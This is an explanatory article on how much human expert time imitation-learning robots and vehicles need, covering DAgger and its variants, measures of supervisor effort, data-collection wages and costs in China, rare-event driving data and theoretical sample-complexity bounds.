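# The cost of human experts in training and evaluating imitation-learning policies for safety-critical tasks

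## What does the expert do when a machine learns by imitation?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert. It suits tasks such as driving or folding clothes, where people can show the right behaviour far more easily than they can write it down as rules or as a score for a computer to maximise. The expert is usually a person but can also be a program. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) includes computational agents among its "teachers". Training and evaluating a machine that could injure someone takes a lot of paid human time, because somebody has to show the task, correct mistakes, stand by to prevent accidents and judge whether the result is good enough.

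Take a car that has to learn to keep its lane. Several times a second a camera delivers an image, and something must turn that image into a steering angle. The rule that does so is the *policy*, nowadays usually a neural network whose internal numbers training adjusts. To get training data, a person drives the car along the road while a computer records each image together with the steering angle at that moment. One such recording, from the start of the task to its end, is a *demonstration*. The steering angle that the expert gives as right for one image is a *label*. Ten minutes of driving at ten images a second yields 6,000 labels, and the driver does nothing for them beyond driving. (Usage varies. Gavenski and colleagues apply the word "demonstration" to a single pair of situation and action, so two papers that count demonstrations may be counting different things.)

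The simplest use of these recordings is *behaviour cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning with the images as inputs and the driver's steering as the correct outputs. Lane keeping was an early success. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a very small network, with five units in its middle layer, to steer a modified Chevy van from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. After a person had driven the van for about five minutes at about 4 miles per hour, the network could steer it at up to 20 miles per hour.

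### How small mistakes grow

Pomerleau also saw that the recordings lacked images from a car drifting towards the verge and examples of steering back, because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road.

Suppose the trained policy steers slightly too far to the left. The car is now nearer the edge than the driver ever was, and its camera records an image unlike those in the training recordings. The policy's output for such an image is less reliable, so the next error tends to be larger and takes the car somewhere still less familiar. This problem is called *compounding error*. Pomerleau addressed it by shifting and rotating each camera image in software to create 14 more, showing the view from elsewhere on the road, and computing the steering that would bring the van back. This method works for lane keeping because there is a formula for the right correction, which most tasks lack.

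More demonstrations of the same kind may not help at all. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track from which the kart could fall, and counted the falls per lap. Under behaviour cloning the count did not improve as laps of human driving accumulated, because the laps were nearly all alike. (In the worst case, they note, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task.)

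Their alternative was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and most of the methods that try to save expert time descend from it. In its plain form it runs as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the action that would have been right.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

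The car's drifting is now useful because it adds the missing images to the data, along with the steering that corrects the drift. In the racing game, each round used one lap, or about 1,000 labels. After five rounds the kart almost never fell, and after fifteen it never did. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, use the term *interactive imitation learning* for the wider family of methods in which a human teacher corrects the policy while it runs.

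### Why labelling is awkward for a person

Step 3 is easy for a program but harder for a person, who has to turn a steering wheel that has no effect while the policy drives the car.

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) had a human pilot label the correct steering for a small drone that had to fly between trees. The pilot could easily choose left or right but had trouble judging how sharply to turn, and often turned too hard, because the drone did not respond to the joystick. The labels also came late because the pilot had to react to what the drone had just done. To help, the researchers drew a line on the pilot's screen showing roughly where the current command would have sent the drone, and they let the pilot label afterwards from video at a third of the real speed. The slow replay gave better labels,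 but each minute of flight took three minutes of the pilot's time. The pilot could also take over or force an emergency landing before a crash, so the data covered only situations short of a crash.

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, found that a robot arm learned less well from after-the-fact labels than from more demonstrations. Ten students taught the arm to push one object clear of its neighbours. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then, on separate turns, added either 40 more demonstrations or 40 sets of labels, which they entered with a mouse while watching half-speed video of the robot's own attempts. The policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40%. Five of the students later tried to reproduce,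 in the labelling interface, the commands they had given with the controller. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward and backward movement, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Bad labels may not explain the whole gap. The robot's own attempts also took it into odd positions that called for harder manoeuvres, and the policies trained on those attempts had larger errors on held-out data. The study was also only a pilot with one task. Still, when a program supplied the labels in a simulated grid world, the two ways of collecting data worked equally well for a sufficiently flexible model, so at least part of the difficulty seems to come from the limits of what people can do.

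DAgger has an optional setting in which a weighted coin toss decides at each time step whether the expert's action or the learner's controls the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that a driver experiences the constant switching as a lag in the steering and changes behaviour to compensate. They proposed that the person should watch the policy drive, take the wheel when the situation seems unsafe, steer back to safety without interruption, and then hand control back. Only the steering from those stretches enters the training data. On a simulated road with stationary cars to avoid, this led to fewer collisions and road departures than DAgger for the same number of labels. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had more of the control, and the researchers suspect this was because the labels got worse.

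A period when the expert has control in this way is called an *intervention*. The method is *human-gated* because a person watches and decides when to intervene. In *robot-gated* learning, a rule or model called the *gate* monitors the run and calls the expert when it detects signs of trouble. Human gating is still in everyday use. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robotics competition that year, used it to train a real robot to fold garments. The developer took over by remote control the moment a fold began to fail, corrected it and handed back control. Training gave the corrections the most weight and reduced the weight of the five seconds before each takeover to zero. The developer concentrated on the hardest starting positions, and later judged part of that effort wasted because the final round turned out easier.

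### Four jobs, and what danger adds to them

*Demonstrating* a task requires skill and takes about as long as the task itself, plus the time to reset the scene. The expert can do the *labelling* later, at a desk, but with the loss of quality described above.

Watching and taking over is a different sort of work because the expert must pay attention even when nothing goes wrong. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) describes the need for an expert who watches constantly and reacts in time, with no guarantee of how many corrections the policy will need before it is good enough.

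*Evaluating* means running the finished policy many times and judging each run. Laskey and colleagues ran every policy 30 times. In *Reward-DAgger*, a study of a robot-gated method, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) ran each version of a policy 20 times on each of four real tasks. A human annotator judged whether an expert could still have rescued the run when the gate fired. Papers on saving expert effort seldom include evaluation in their effort figures.

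The jobs can also require more than one person. When Kelly and colleagues moved their experiment to a real car, the expert used an auxiliary wheel and pedals, and a separate safety driver monitored the car throughout.

A task is safety-critical when a mistake can cause serious harm, which may be irreversible. DAgger improves a policy by letting it make mistakes. These are harmless in a racing game, but on a road somebody has to stop the car before it causes harm. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that, for robots in general, a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its plan cannot continue. Dangerous situations are also rare. A lane-keeping car may run for hours before a child steps off the kerb, and expert data contains even fewer such moments because good drivers avoid risky situations when they can. A person supervising the car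 may therefore spend hours watching to provide a few seconds of useful correction. A designer cannot simply cut these hours because, as Gao and colleagues observe, fewer interventions may reduce cost, but withholding help that the machine needs can undermine safety.

### Measuring the effort

Researchers count expert effort in several ways.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
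| Demonstrations | Complete recordings of the task | Their length, spoiled takes, setting up again |
| Labels | Single situations with an expert action attached | Whether a label took thought or came free with driving |
| Interventions, or switches of control | Stretches of expert control; a stretch that ends in a handback makes two switches | How long each stretch lasts, and the watching in between |
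| Expert-involved steps | Time steps during which the expert must watch or act | How demanding each step is |
| Return on human effort | Task success divided by a measure of the help used | Whatever the chosen measure of help leaves out |

The amount of expert involvement reported depends heavily on what is counted. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), which introduced a robot-gated method, also reports figures for HG-DAgger, a human-gated method, on a simulated peg-fitting task. With a person on hand after training, there were 23 interventions. The person acted for 342 time steps, or 14% of the total, and the robot acted for 2,071. But a human-gated method also needs the person to watch while the robot acts, so the expert was involved in all 2,413 steps.

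Shares of time can mislead in a similar way. *Recova* (2026), a study of robots that recover from their own failures, describes a 14-minute session with four robot stations running at once, in which human control took up 11% of the combined station time. If all four stations ran throughout and one operator served them, that operator spent about six of the 14 minutes at the controls.

Another approach is to hold the amount of human control constant and compare results. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) allowed each method nearly the same amount of active human control. When that time went to corrections requested by its gate, success rates on two tasks were 84% and 78%, compared with 58% and 46% when it went to additional full demonstrations. This comparison is fairer than one based on the number of interventions, but it doesn't count time spent watching. Measuring time also doesn't capture mental effort.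 *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of how people direct groups of robots, counts choosing what to attend to, taking in a new situation and planning a response as part of interaction effort.

*Return on human effort* combines success and help in one number. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, introduced it for a few people who supervise many robots. They divide the total reward that the fleet collects by one plus the total human time spent helping, and multiply by the number of people per robot. Human time here includes physically resetting a robot that has fallen over or got stuck. *IIFL* (2023), a later study of robot fleets, uses the same idea. Li and colleagues simplify it to whole episodes, an episode being one attempt at the task:

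$$\text{return on human effort} = \frac{\text{success rate}}{1 + \text{share of episodes with an intervention}}$$

The success rate is for the policy and the expert together. If they succeed in 90% of episodes and the expert steps in during half of all episodes, the score is 0.9 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.6. Li and colleagues count episodes because in their set-up the expert, once called, keeps control until the episode ends. If the expert could hand control back sooner, the formula would treat a two-second correction and a ten-minute rescue as equal, whereas the fleet version would not. The two versions use different scales, so comparing scores from different papers means little.

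The score has a more serious problem when the task is dangerous. A policy that never receives help and succeeds in 60% of episodes also scores 0.6. A car that leaves the road on four trips in ten, with nobody aboard to prevent it, therefore ties with the supervised car in the example, which fails on one trip in ten. A policy that receives help in every episode and never fails scores only 0.5. Hoque and colleagues mention minimising violations of safety constraints as an alternative objective, but they chose return on human effort for fleets.

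## What does an expert demonstration cost?

The most detailed public prices for demonstrations come from China, which had at least 30 centres for collecting robot data by the end of 2025, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*. In these centres, people spend the day on *teleoperation*, in which a person moves a set of controls, the robot follows, and a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that the recordings closely match what the robot can do because they come from the robot itself. But each recording takes up the time of both a robot and a person.

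### An hour of usable robot data

He He, a vice-president in JD.com's technology group, told an industry panel in August 2026 that eight hours of teleoperation had produced only one hour of usable data a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* ["45 yuan an hour: the data gig worker has arrived"]).

Some operator time is lost to failed takes. At a training centre in Shandong province, operators work about seven and a half hours a day towards a quota of recordings that pass inspection. A failed take doesn't count, so the operator has to repeat it. Changing the scene also takes time. At a station where a robot handles drinks orders, the items are moved before every take, and the cups and bags are changed after every ten. Some tasks need a second person just to reset the scene. These details come from *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 estimate of the cost of a usable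 hour by the newsletter insidecm.

The estimate uses two output figures that journalists reported from the data centre of AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker. The drinks station recorded about 200 clips a day of roughly 11 seconds each, or 36 minutes. The whole site averaged only 6.6 minutes of recordings per robot per day over its first nine months. insidecm assumed one operator per robot, wages of 21–26 yuan an hour (about $3–4), and a robot that costs 308,100 yuan and lasts three years.

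| | One busy station | Whole site, nine-month average |
|---|---|---|
| Usable recordings per robot per day | 36 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Operator hours per usable hour | 13–16 | 68–86 |
| Wages per usable hour | 265–416 yuan | 1,431–2,244 yuan |
| Wear of the robot per usable hour | 473 yuan | 2,555 yuan |
| Total | 740–890 yuan | 3,990–4,800 yuan |

Buyers pay 500–1,000 yuan for a usable hour, so a centre whose costs matched the site-wide average would lose money on every hour it sold. That average is probably too high, because it counts every calendar day, including any when nobody worked, and is based on 100 robots from the start. The same calculation with JD.com's ratio of one usable hour in eight gives about 450–490 yuan. A well-run centre therefore seems to spend several hundred yuan per usable hour on wages and machinery, and a badly run one could spend several times that.

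In both columns the robot costs more than the operator, because it loses value whether or not anyone is using it. Keeping the robots busy would save more than paying lower wages. If the robot lasts five years, depreciation at the busy station falls to 284 yuan, about the same as the lowest wage figure.

The totals exclude premises, inspection and annotation (describing what happens in each recording). An executive quoted in an article from the Fujian government (2026) estimated that each robot in continuous use needs about three technical staff across annotation, algorithms and maintenance. This is a company's claim about the jobs it creates. If it is right, a site with one shift and one operator per robot has more technical staff than operators.

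There is no separate allowance for training the operators either. That cost may be small for simple tasks. In Yicai Global's *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, collectors say the job is easy to learn but takes patience to do well. Their employer requires only a high-school education and an age between 18 and 40.

### Filming people at work

A cheaper method uses no robot. A person wears a head-mounted camera that records their hands while they do ordinary work. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, and she sells herself to the robots") (Yi, 2026) describes a garment factory that pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera. Scroll.in reported on Gao Bo, a woman in her 50s who films her own housework six hours a day for 20 yuan an hour.

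Equipment for collecting demonstrations without teleoperation is also cheaper. *AoE* (2026) puts the equipment for one teleoperator at more than $50,000, compared with $300–800 for a hand-held gripper with a camera and more than $2,000 for wearable devices such as motion-capture gloves. It proposes filming with a smartphone on a neck strap. The Standard reports that people who collect data with hand-held grippers earn about 20 yuan an hour or 200 yuan a day.

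Advertised pay can overstate what collectors earn. When the data company Mifeng presented its crowd-work platform in August 2026, staff quoted 45 yuan an hour. Yi found that by November the basic rate was 20 yuan per valid hour, and collectors reached 45 only with daily bonuses. The company also rents out the equipment for 19–39 yuan a day. A collector who delivers four valid hours in a day at the basic rate and pays 39 yuan in rent keeps 41 yuan, or about 10 yuan per valid hour. Rejected footage costs the company little because collectors aren't paid for the time they spend recording it.

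Preparing footage for training may cost much more than filming it. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500–700 yuan to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). Software or people must discard the useless parts, annotate the rest and work out the hands' positions in three dimensions. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model* also describes processing human data as labour-intensive.

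A supplier with the expert's costs would lose money at the price Yi gives, 100–300 yuan for an hour of data collected without a robot. The two figures may be for different products. EconoTimes notes that some buyers specify the lighting, background and movements they want, and exclusive terms may prevent the supplier from selling the same footage twice. Lightly processed footage of ordinary factory work should cost less.

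If the expert is right, an hour of prepared video costs 600–800 yuan, close to what an hour of teleoperation costs at the busy station before annotation. Video has a clearer advantage in volume. JD.com plans to gather ten million hours in two years with up to 600,000 people, and no company could supply that many robots.

But video lacks information that a robot needs. It doesn't show how hard the fingers press when a hand closes round a glass. It also contains no motor commands, so a program has to infer them from the movement of a human hand, which has a different shape and strength from a robot's gripper. Teleoperation records the robot's own movements but only partly solves the problem of touch. Potter points out that the operator often cannot feel the object and so may handle it clumsily. For a robot that lifts a patient or works beside people on an assembly line, the missing information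 about force affects safety as well as success.

The results so far suggest that video can add to robot data without replacing it. Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 model on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, and average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%, Yi reports. At 100–300 yuan an hour, 400,000 hours would cost 40–120 million yuan. Another project, EgoScale, used 20,854 hours of video and raised a robot hand's average success rate by 54% over a version without this preliminary training. Its training also included matched recordings of people and robots doing the same things, followed by the robot's own practice data, so the gain does not show what video alone can do, as EconoTimes points out. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, says in the Scroll.in article that there is not yet enough evidence that either teleoperation or first-person video will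 produce robots that can work in any environment.

Bought data of either kind can also disappoint. Robot makers told Yicai Global that quality varies between suppliers and that collection centres lack the complexity of real factories (*China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026).

### The load on the operator

Wages do not show how tiring the work is. The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Booher et al., 2019), in which 54 people operated three robot arms over the internet. The participants watched a video stream in a browser and controlled the arm by moving a smartphone in the air. In one week they recorded 2,144 demonstrations, totaling 111 hours.

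Afterwards they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. They rated each item on a 21-point scale, and the researchers added up the six averages. Stacking cups and bowls into a tower scored 76.9, searching a cluttered bin for objects 53.9, and laying out laundry 51.5.

Physical demand scores were similar for the tower and the bin (11.8 and 11.1), but the tower scored much higher for time pressure (12.2 against 6.0) and frustration (13.1 against 7.5). Participants could always make the tower taller, and most kept building until their five minutes ran out. The way a task is set up can therefore make the same controls much more stressful. The scores come from volunteers using a phone and may understate the strain of a full-time job. In one scenario at the Shandong centre, collectors repeat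 a single sequence of actions more than a thousand times.

On the search and laundry tasks, completion times fell steadily as people gained experience. They turned the phone more but didn't move it any harder, which suggests they had learned finer control. An operator's first hours are therefore partly training, even if the robot is already recording.

### How many demonstrations does a task need?

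The cost of teaching a task by demonstration is the cost of one demonstration multiplied by the number needed. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured that number for a robot arm built from a few hundred dollars' worth of parts. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball into a basket while ignoring two red ones.

One operator recorded 225 demonstrations of about 17 seconds each. Cowling held back 25 and grouped the other 200 into nested sets, so that the set of 25 contained the set of 12, and so on up to the full 200. Cowling then trained four kinds of policy on each set. The arm made 1,340 scored runs, and policies were compared on the same ten arrangements of the balls.

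ACT and π0.5 show the pattern. ACT is a fairly small network that learns the task with no earlier training on robot data. π0.5 has about four billion internal numbers, or weights, and was trained on data from many robots before Cowling adjusted part of it for this task.

| Demonstrations | Recording time | Successes in 40 runs, ACT | Successes in 40 runs, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 minutes | 1 | 16 |
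| 25 | 7 minutes | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 14 minutes | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 28 minutes | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 57 minutes | 35 | 29 |

With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed the gripper beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball in most runs but often lost its grip, and with 100, both problems had almost disappeared. Going from 50 to 100 demonstrations took only 14 more minutes of recording and doubled the number of successes, but adding another 100 produced no measurable gain.

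The last 28 minutes may still have been useful. Every ACT model trained for the same number of steps, which meant about 130 passes through the data with 12 demonstrations but only about eight with 200. Longer training might have improved the results from the larger set. The experiment also covers only one task, and 40 runs leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell whether ACT is better than π0.5 at 100 demonstrations.

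π0.5 has a large and clear advantage when there are few demonstrations. It saves the local operator time only because other people had already supplied the robot data for its earlier training. Their work is spread over every task the model later learns, so the model can save time overall if enough people use it.

The same recordings can also be nearly useless or quite useful depending on how they are edited and used in training. Cowling improved two policies this way, where collecting more demonstrations would have been expensive. When Cowling adjusted only 0.07% of the weights of π0.5, it succeeded in 4 of 110 runs. Training about a sixth of the model raised this to 130 of 200. Another policy, Diffusion Policy, failed to start moving in 106 of 110 runs. Most of the demonstrations began with a few seconds in which the operator had not yet moved, and the policy had apparently learned to stay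 still. After Cowling cut those seconds and retrained the policy, it failed to start in only 15 of 150 runs.

At the busy-station rate in the earlier estimate, 100 demonstrations of this length would cost about 350–420 yuan. One narrow task is cheap, but variety raises the cost. A collector told Yicai Global that a client who wants a robot to fold clothes may ask for separate recordings on a bed, beside a sofa and next to a washing machine. Testing also takes time. With a 20-second reset after each run, the 1,340 runs could have taken nearly 19 hours, compared with about one hour of recorded demonstrations. A failure rate of 3 in 40 is acceptable for this task only because the worst outcome is losing a felt ball.

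### Driving data and rare events

In July 2026, Cang Yu of the robot maker Galbot said the data problem was harder in robotics than in autonomous driving, according to Gasgoo's *Galbot's Cang Yu* (2026). One likely reason is that a car with cameras can record the road, steering and braking during an ordinary commute, without anyone paying the driver. People don't teleoperate robot arms as part of their daily routine, so those demonstrations have to be collected separately.

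Ordinary driving, however, contains little of what a safe policy most needs to learn. Suppose that a particular kind of near-crash, such as a cyclist swerving in front of the car, happens once in 10,000 km, and that a developer wants 100 examples. If the cars average 50 km/h, the driving time needed is

$$\text{hours} = \frac{100 \times 10{,}000\ \text{km}}{50\ \text{km/h}} = 20{,}000.$$

Driving 20,000 hours would take one driver 2,500 eight-hour days, or a fleet of 1,000 cars 20 hours each. Because the events occur at random, 20,000 hours yields 100 examples only on average. To have a 95% chance of at least 100, the developer needs about 23,400 hours, assuming the events are independent and occur at a constant rate.

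If the developer pays test drivers $25 an hour, 20,000 hours cost $500,000, or $5,000 per example. If customers drive instead, the developer pays no driver wages, but someone still has to find the events. Suppose software flags every true event, with one false alarm per 100 km, and a person needs one minute to check each clip.

| The event happens once in | Distance for 100 examples | Driving time | Checking time | Checking time per example |
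|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 100,000 km | 2,000 hours | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
| 10,000 km | 1 million km | 20,000 hours | 168 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 100,000 km | 10 million km | 200,000 hours | 1,668 hours | 17 hours |

If the event is ten times rarer, each example takes ten times as much driving time and almost exactly ten times as much checking time. A better filter would reduce the checking time but not the distance driven.

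A near-crash doesn't always contain a good demonstration, because the driver may have been looking at a phone, braked late and escaped by luck. If only one in four shows a reaction worth copying, 100 good examples require 400 near-crashes, or 80,000 hours of driving. An expert can instead label the recordings afterwards, but the resulting demonstrations are somewhat worse.

A developer cannot safely stage near-crashes on a public road. A test track with dummies in place of people is safer, but each scene takes time to set up and the driver knows something is about to happen. A simulator removes the danger, but recruiting drivers for it still costs money.

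### What makes an expert scarce

A company can hire operators to demonstrate folding clothes for 21–26 yuan an hour, but that wage won't hire someone who can suture with a surgical robot or recover a skidding car. People with those skills have usually trained for years, and each hour of demonstration takes them away from their other work. Skill varied widely even among users of Mandlekar and colleagues' phone controls, which anyone could try after a five-minute tutorial.

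Hiring more people does not necessarily help, because they may do the task differently. Mandlekar and colleagues tried behaviour cloning on all the laundry demonstrations and failed, and they attributed the failure to the variety of methods people had used. Some participants lifted and dragged the cloth by a corner, while others moved one side and then pushed the remaining flap open. A simple policy trained to match all the demonstrations may produce a movement somewhere between them that doesn't work. The researchers had some success only when they restricted the data to segments in which the arm moved to a corner of the towel and lifted it. Cowling avoided much of this problem by having one person record every demonstration, but this limits the data to what one person has time to record.

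Liability further limits who can give demonstrations. Potter notes that teleoperators sometimes forget they are still connected to the robot and make a sudden movement it cannot handle. Mandlekar and colleagues had the robots watched by staff who could contact the operators directly, and their app checked that people held the phone properly and moved slowly. In traffic or an operating theatre, the person at the controls also needs a licence or professional qualification, and somebody must be liable for any injury. Although a company can accept footage of housework from almost anyone with a camera, it cannot let the same people demonstrate emergency braking among pedestrians.

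## How many expert labels are needed in principle?

Experiments such as Cowling's measure how much expert data one task needs. Theorists have instead looked for *bounds*, guarantees that hold for every task that meets certain assumptions. A bound shows how the number of labels grows when a task gets longer or its mistakes get more serious, but it rarely predicts how many labels a particular robot will need.

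### Why longer tasks are harder

Suppose a task takes $H$ steps (its *horizon*) and each wrong step loses up to one point. In the kinds of situation the expert encountered, a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, which gives about $H\varepsilon$ mistakes over the whole task. In the worst case, the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, which loses up to $H$ points. The loss from behaviour cloning can therefore reach $H \times H\varepsilon = H^2\varepsilon$, the result Ross and colleagues start from.

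With 1,000 steps per run and one mistake per 10,000 steps, about one run in ten contains a mistake. If each mistake loses 1,000 points, the average loss is 100 points per run. Doubling the task to 2,000 steps quadruples the average loss to 400 points if the loss per mistake also doubles.

The loss is much smaller if mistakes are easy to correct. Let $\mu$, the *recoverability constant*, be the most points that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over at the next step and finishes the task. DAgger's bound is $\mu H\varepsilon$ plus a constant. If $\mu$ is 10, the first term in the example is one point instead of 100, and doubling the task's length only doubles it. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole task, $\mu$ is as large as $H$ and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

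This comparison slightly favors DAgger. Its $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner visits, which may be harder than the expert's. Ross and colleagues also assume unlimited data in every round and a bowl-shaped ("strongly convex") training loss, which neural networks generally don't have. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds in their guarantee grows with $\mu^2H^2$, which is 100 million in the example, ignoring constants, although DAgger needed only fifteen rounds in their kart-racing experiment.

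### Counting whole demonstrations

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the apparent gap between behaviour cloning and interactive methods on long tasks came from how researchers had analysed behaviour cloning. For more than a decade, the results above had suggested that interaction saves expert effort on these tasks.

They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner chooses among $B$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. Let $R$ be the most reward that one run can earn and $n$ the number of demonstrations. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

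$$\text{expert's average reward} - \text{learner's average reward} \;\le\; \frac{8R\log(2B/\delta)}{n}.$$

The formula no longer includes the horizon $H$. If each step earns up to one point, $R$ equals $H$, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

This is because an expert and a learner that start the same run with the same random events face identical situations until they first choose different actions. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and demonstrations are enough to estimate it. A run in which they disagree loses at most $R$, and any other run loses nothing. The older analysis multiplied the error rate per step by the number of steps, whereas Foster and colleagues treat the whole run as one unit. Their result requires a training loss that scores the probability the policy gives to the expert's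 actions (the *log loss*) and a policy that uses the same rule at every step. With a separate rule for each step, the result depends on $H$ again and interaction can help again, but practical policies almost always use one rule.

Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the loss of any method. They constructed a task with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, in which correcting a mistake lowers the score by at most one point. Even on this task, the loss after $n$ runs can be at least a constant times $H/n$, whether or not the method is interactive. So when expert data is counted in whole runs, no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning in general.

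DAgger can still need less expert data than behaviour cloning on particular tasks. In one example, which Foster and colleagues call somewhat contrived, the expert's opening move is extremely complicated, but a simple second move repairs any bad opening. Behaviour cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the opening, while DAgger can skip it and learn the repair from a few runs.

The guarantee for cloning is loose in absolute terms. With $R = 1{,}000$, a billion candidate policies and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a loss below 100 points takes about 2,000 demonstrations, whereas Cowling's robot arm learned its simple task from 100 demonstrations.

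The assumptions also fail on real robots. A person often sees things that the robot's camera misses, and then none of the learner's candidate policies matches the expert. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) studied a case like this in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*. A robot arm had to push objects aside to reach a target. The expert, a trained network, knew where every object was, but the learner could not see objects hidden by the arm. The learner succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes when trained on 26,373 labels from runs that the expert controlled, and in 87.8% when trained on the same number of labels from runs that the learner controlled. Even with 111,555 labels from expert-controlled runs, it succeeded in only 78.8%.

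Steering poses a different problem because angles are continuous. A learner's angle practically never equals the expert's, so the two differ from the first step and the argument about whole runs gives no useful guarantee. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a stable system, which damps out disturbances by itself. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid this in the worst case. More complex policies, such as those that output several actions at a time, can help in stable systems, and so can demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations. When Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walker with continuous actions, the loss did not grow with the horizon, so the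 worst case does not always occur.

### Counting single labels

A DAgger label and a demonstration can differ in cost, and an expert need not label a whole run. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count individual labelled situations. They still assume that the expert is consistent and that the expert's policy is among the candidates, but they add a cost ratio $C$, the cost of one interactive label divided by that of one label from a demonstration. They take $C$ to be at least 1 because labelling on request is usually more work than demonstrating.

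Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for very little at a time:

1. Run the current policy.
2. Pick one moment of the run at random and ask the expert for the right action there.
3. Update the policy immediately and start again.

After $N$ interactive labels, and leaving out constants and the term for confidence, STAGGER's loss is at most

$$\frac{\mu H\log B}{N}.$$

For the price of those $N$ labels, a developer could buy $CN$ ordinary labels, which make up $CN/H$ demonstrations. Putting that number into the bound for behaviour cloning gives

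$$\frac{R\log B}{CN/H} = \frac{RH\log B}{CN}.$$

Dividing cloning's bound by STAGGER's leaves $R/(C\mu)$. Interaction has the better guarantee when this ratio is well above 1, which is the same as saying that $C$ must be much smaller than $R/\mu$. It has to be much smaller because the bounds omit constants. Take a task with $R = 1{,}000$ and interactive labels that cost three times as much as ordinary ones:

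| Recovery cost $\mu$ | $R/(C\mu)$ | Better guarantee for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | Interaction, by a factor of about 33 |
| 100 | 3.3 | Interaction, by a small margin |
| 333 | 1.0 | Neither |
| 500 | 0.67 | Behaviour cloning, by a factor of 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | Behaviour cloning, by a factor of 3 |

This does not contradict Foster and colleagues. STAGGER takes one label from each run, so 1,000 labels come from 1,000 runs and are far more varied than the 1,000 labels from a single 1,000-step demonstration. But somebody has to carry out those runs, and Li and Zhang assume that running the policy costs nothing.

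Using a separate run for each label is reasonable in a simulator. On a real robot that takes ten steps a second, 1,200 runs of 1,000 steps would last 33 hours, or about half that if each run stopped at the moment chosen for labelling. An expert could record 1,200 ordinary labels in two minutes. If the robot needs supervision while it runs, STAGGER reduces the number of labels but increases the time spent supervising.

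### STAGGER and WARM-STAGGER in simulation

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four walking and running tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with trained networks as the experts. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels. The gain was smaller on two easier tasks, a hopping leg and a four-legged "ant". On a two-legged walker, they judge that interaction would be worthwhile even if its labels cost three times as much.

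They also tried asking the expert to label every step of each run. On the ant and on a running "cheetah", this performed much worse than STAGGER, because an early, bad policy spends the whole run in situations a better policy would never encounter. They suggest something in between, such as 50 labels per run, which gave comparable results in earlier work. At that rate, 1,200 labels would take 24 runs.

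WARM-STAGGER starts from ordinary demonstrations. In its theoretical form, it discards every candidate policy that disagrees with any demonstration, then continues with single labels as before. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the two separate guarantees, so a developer doesn't have to know $\mu$ in advance to choose between the two methods.

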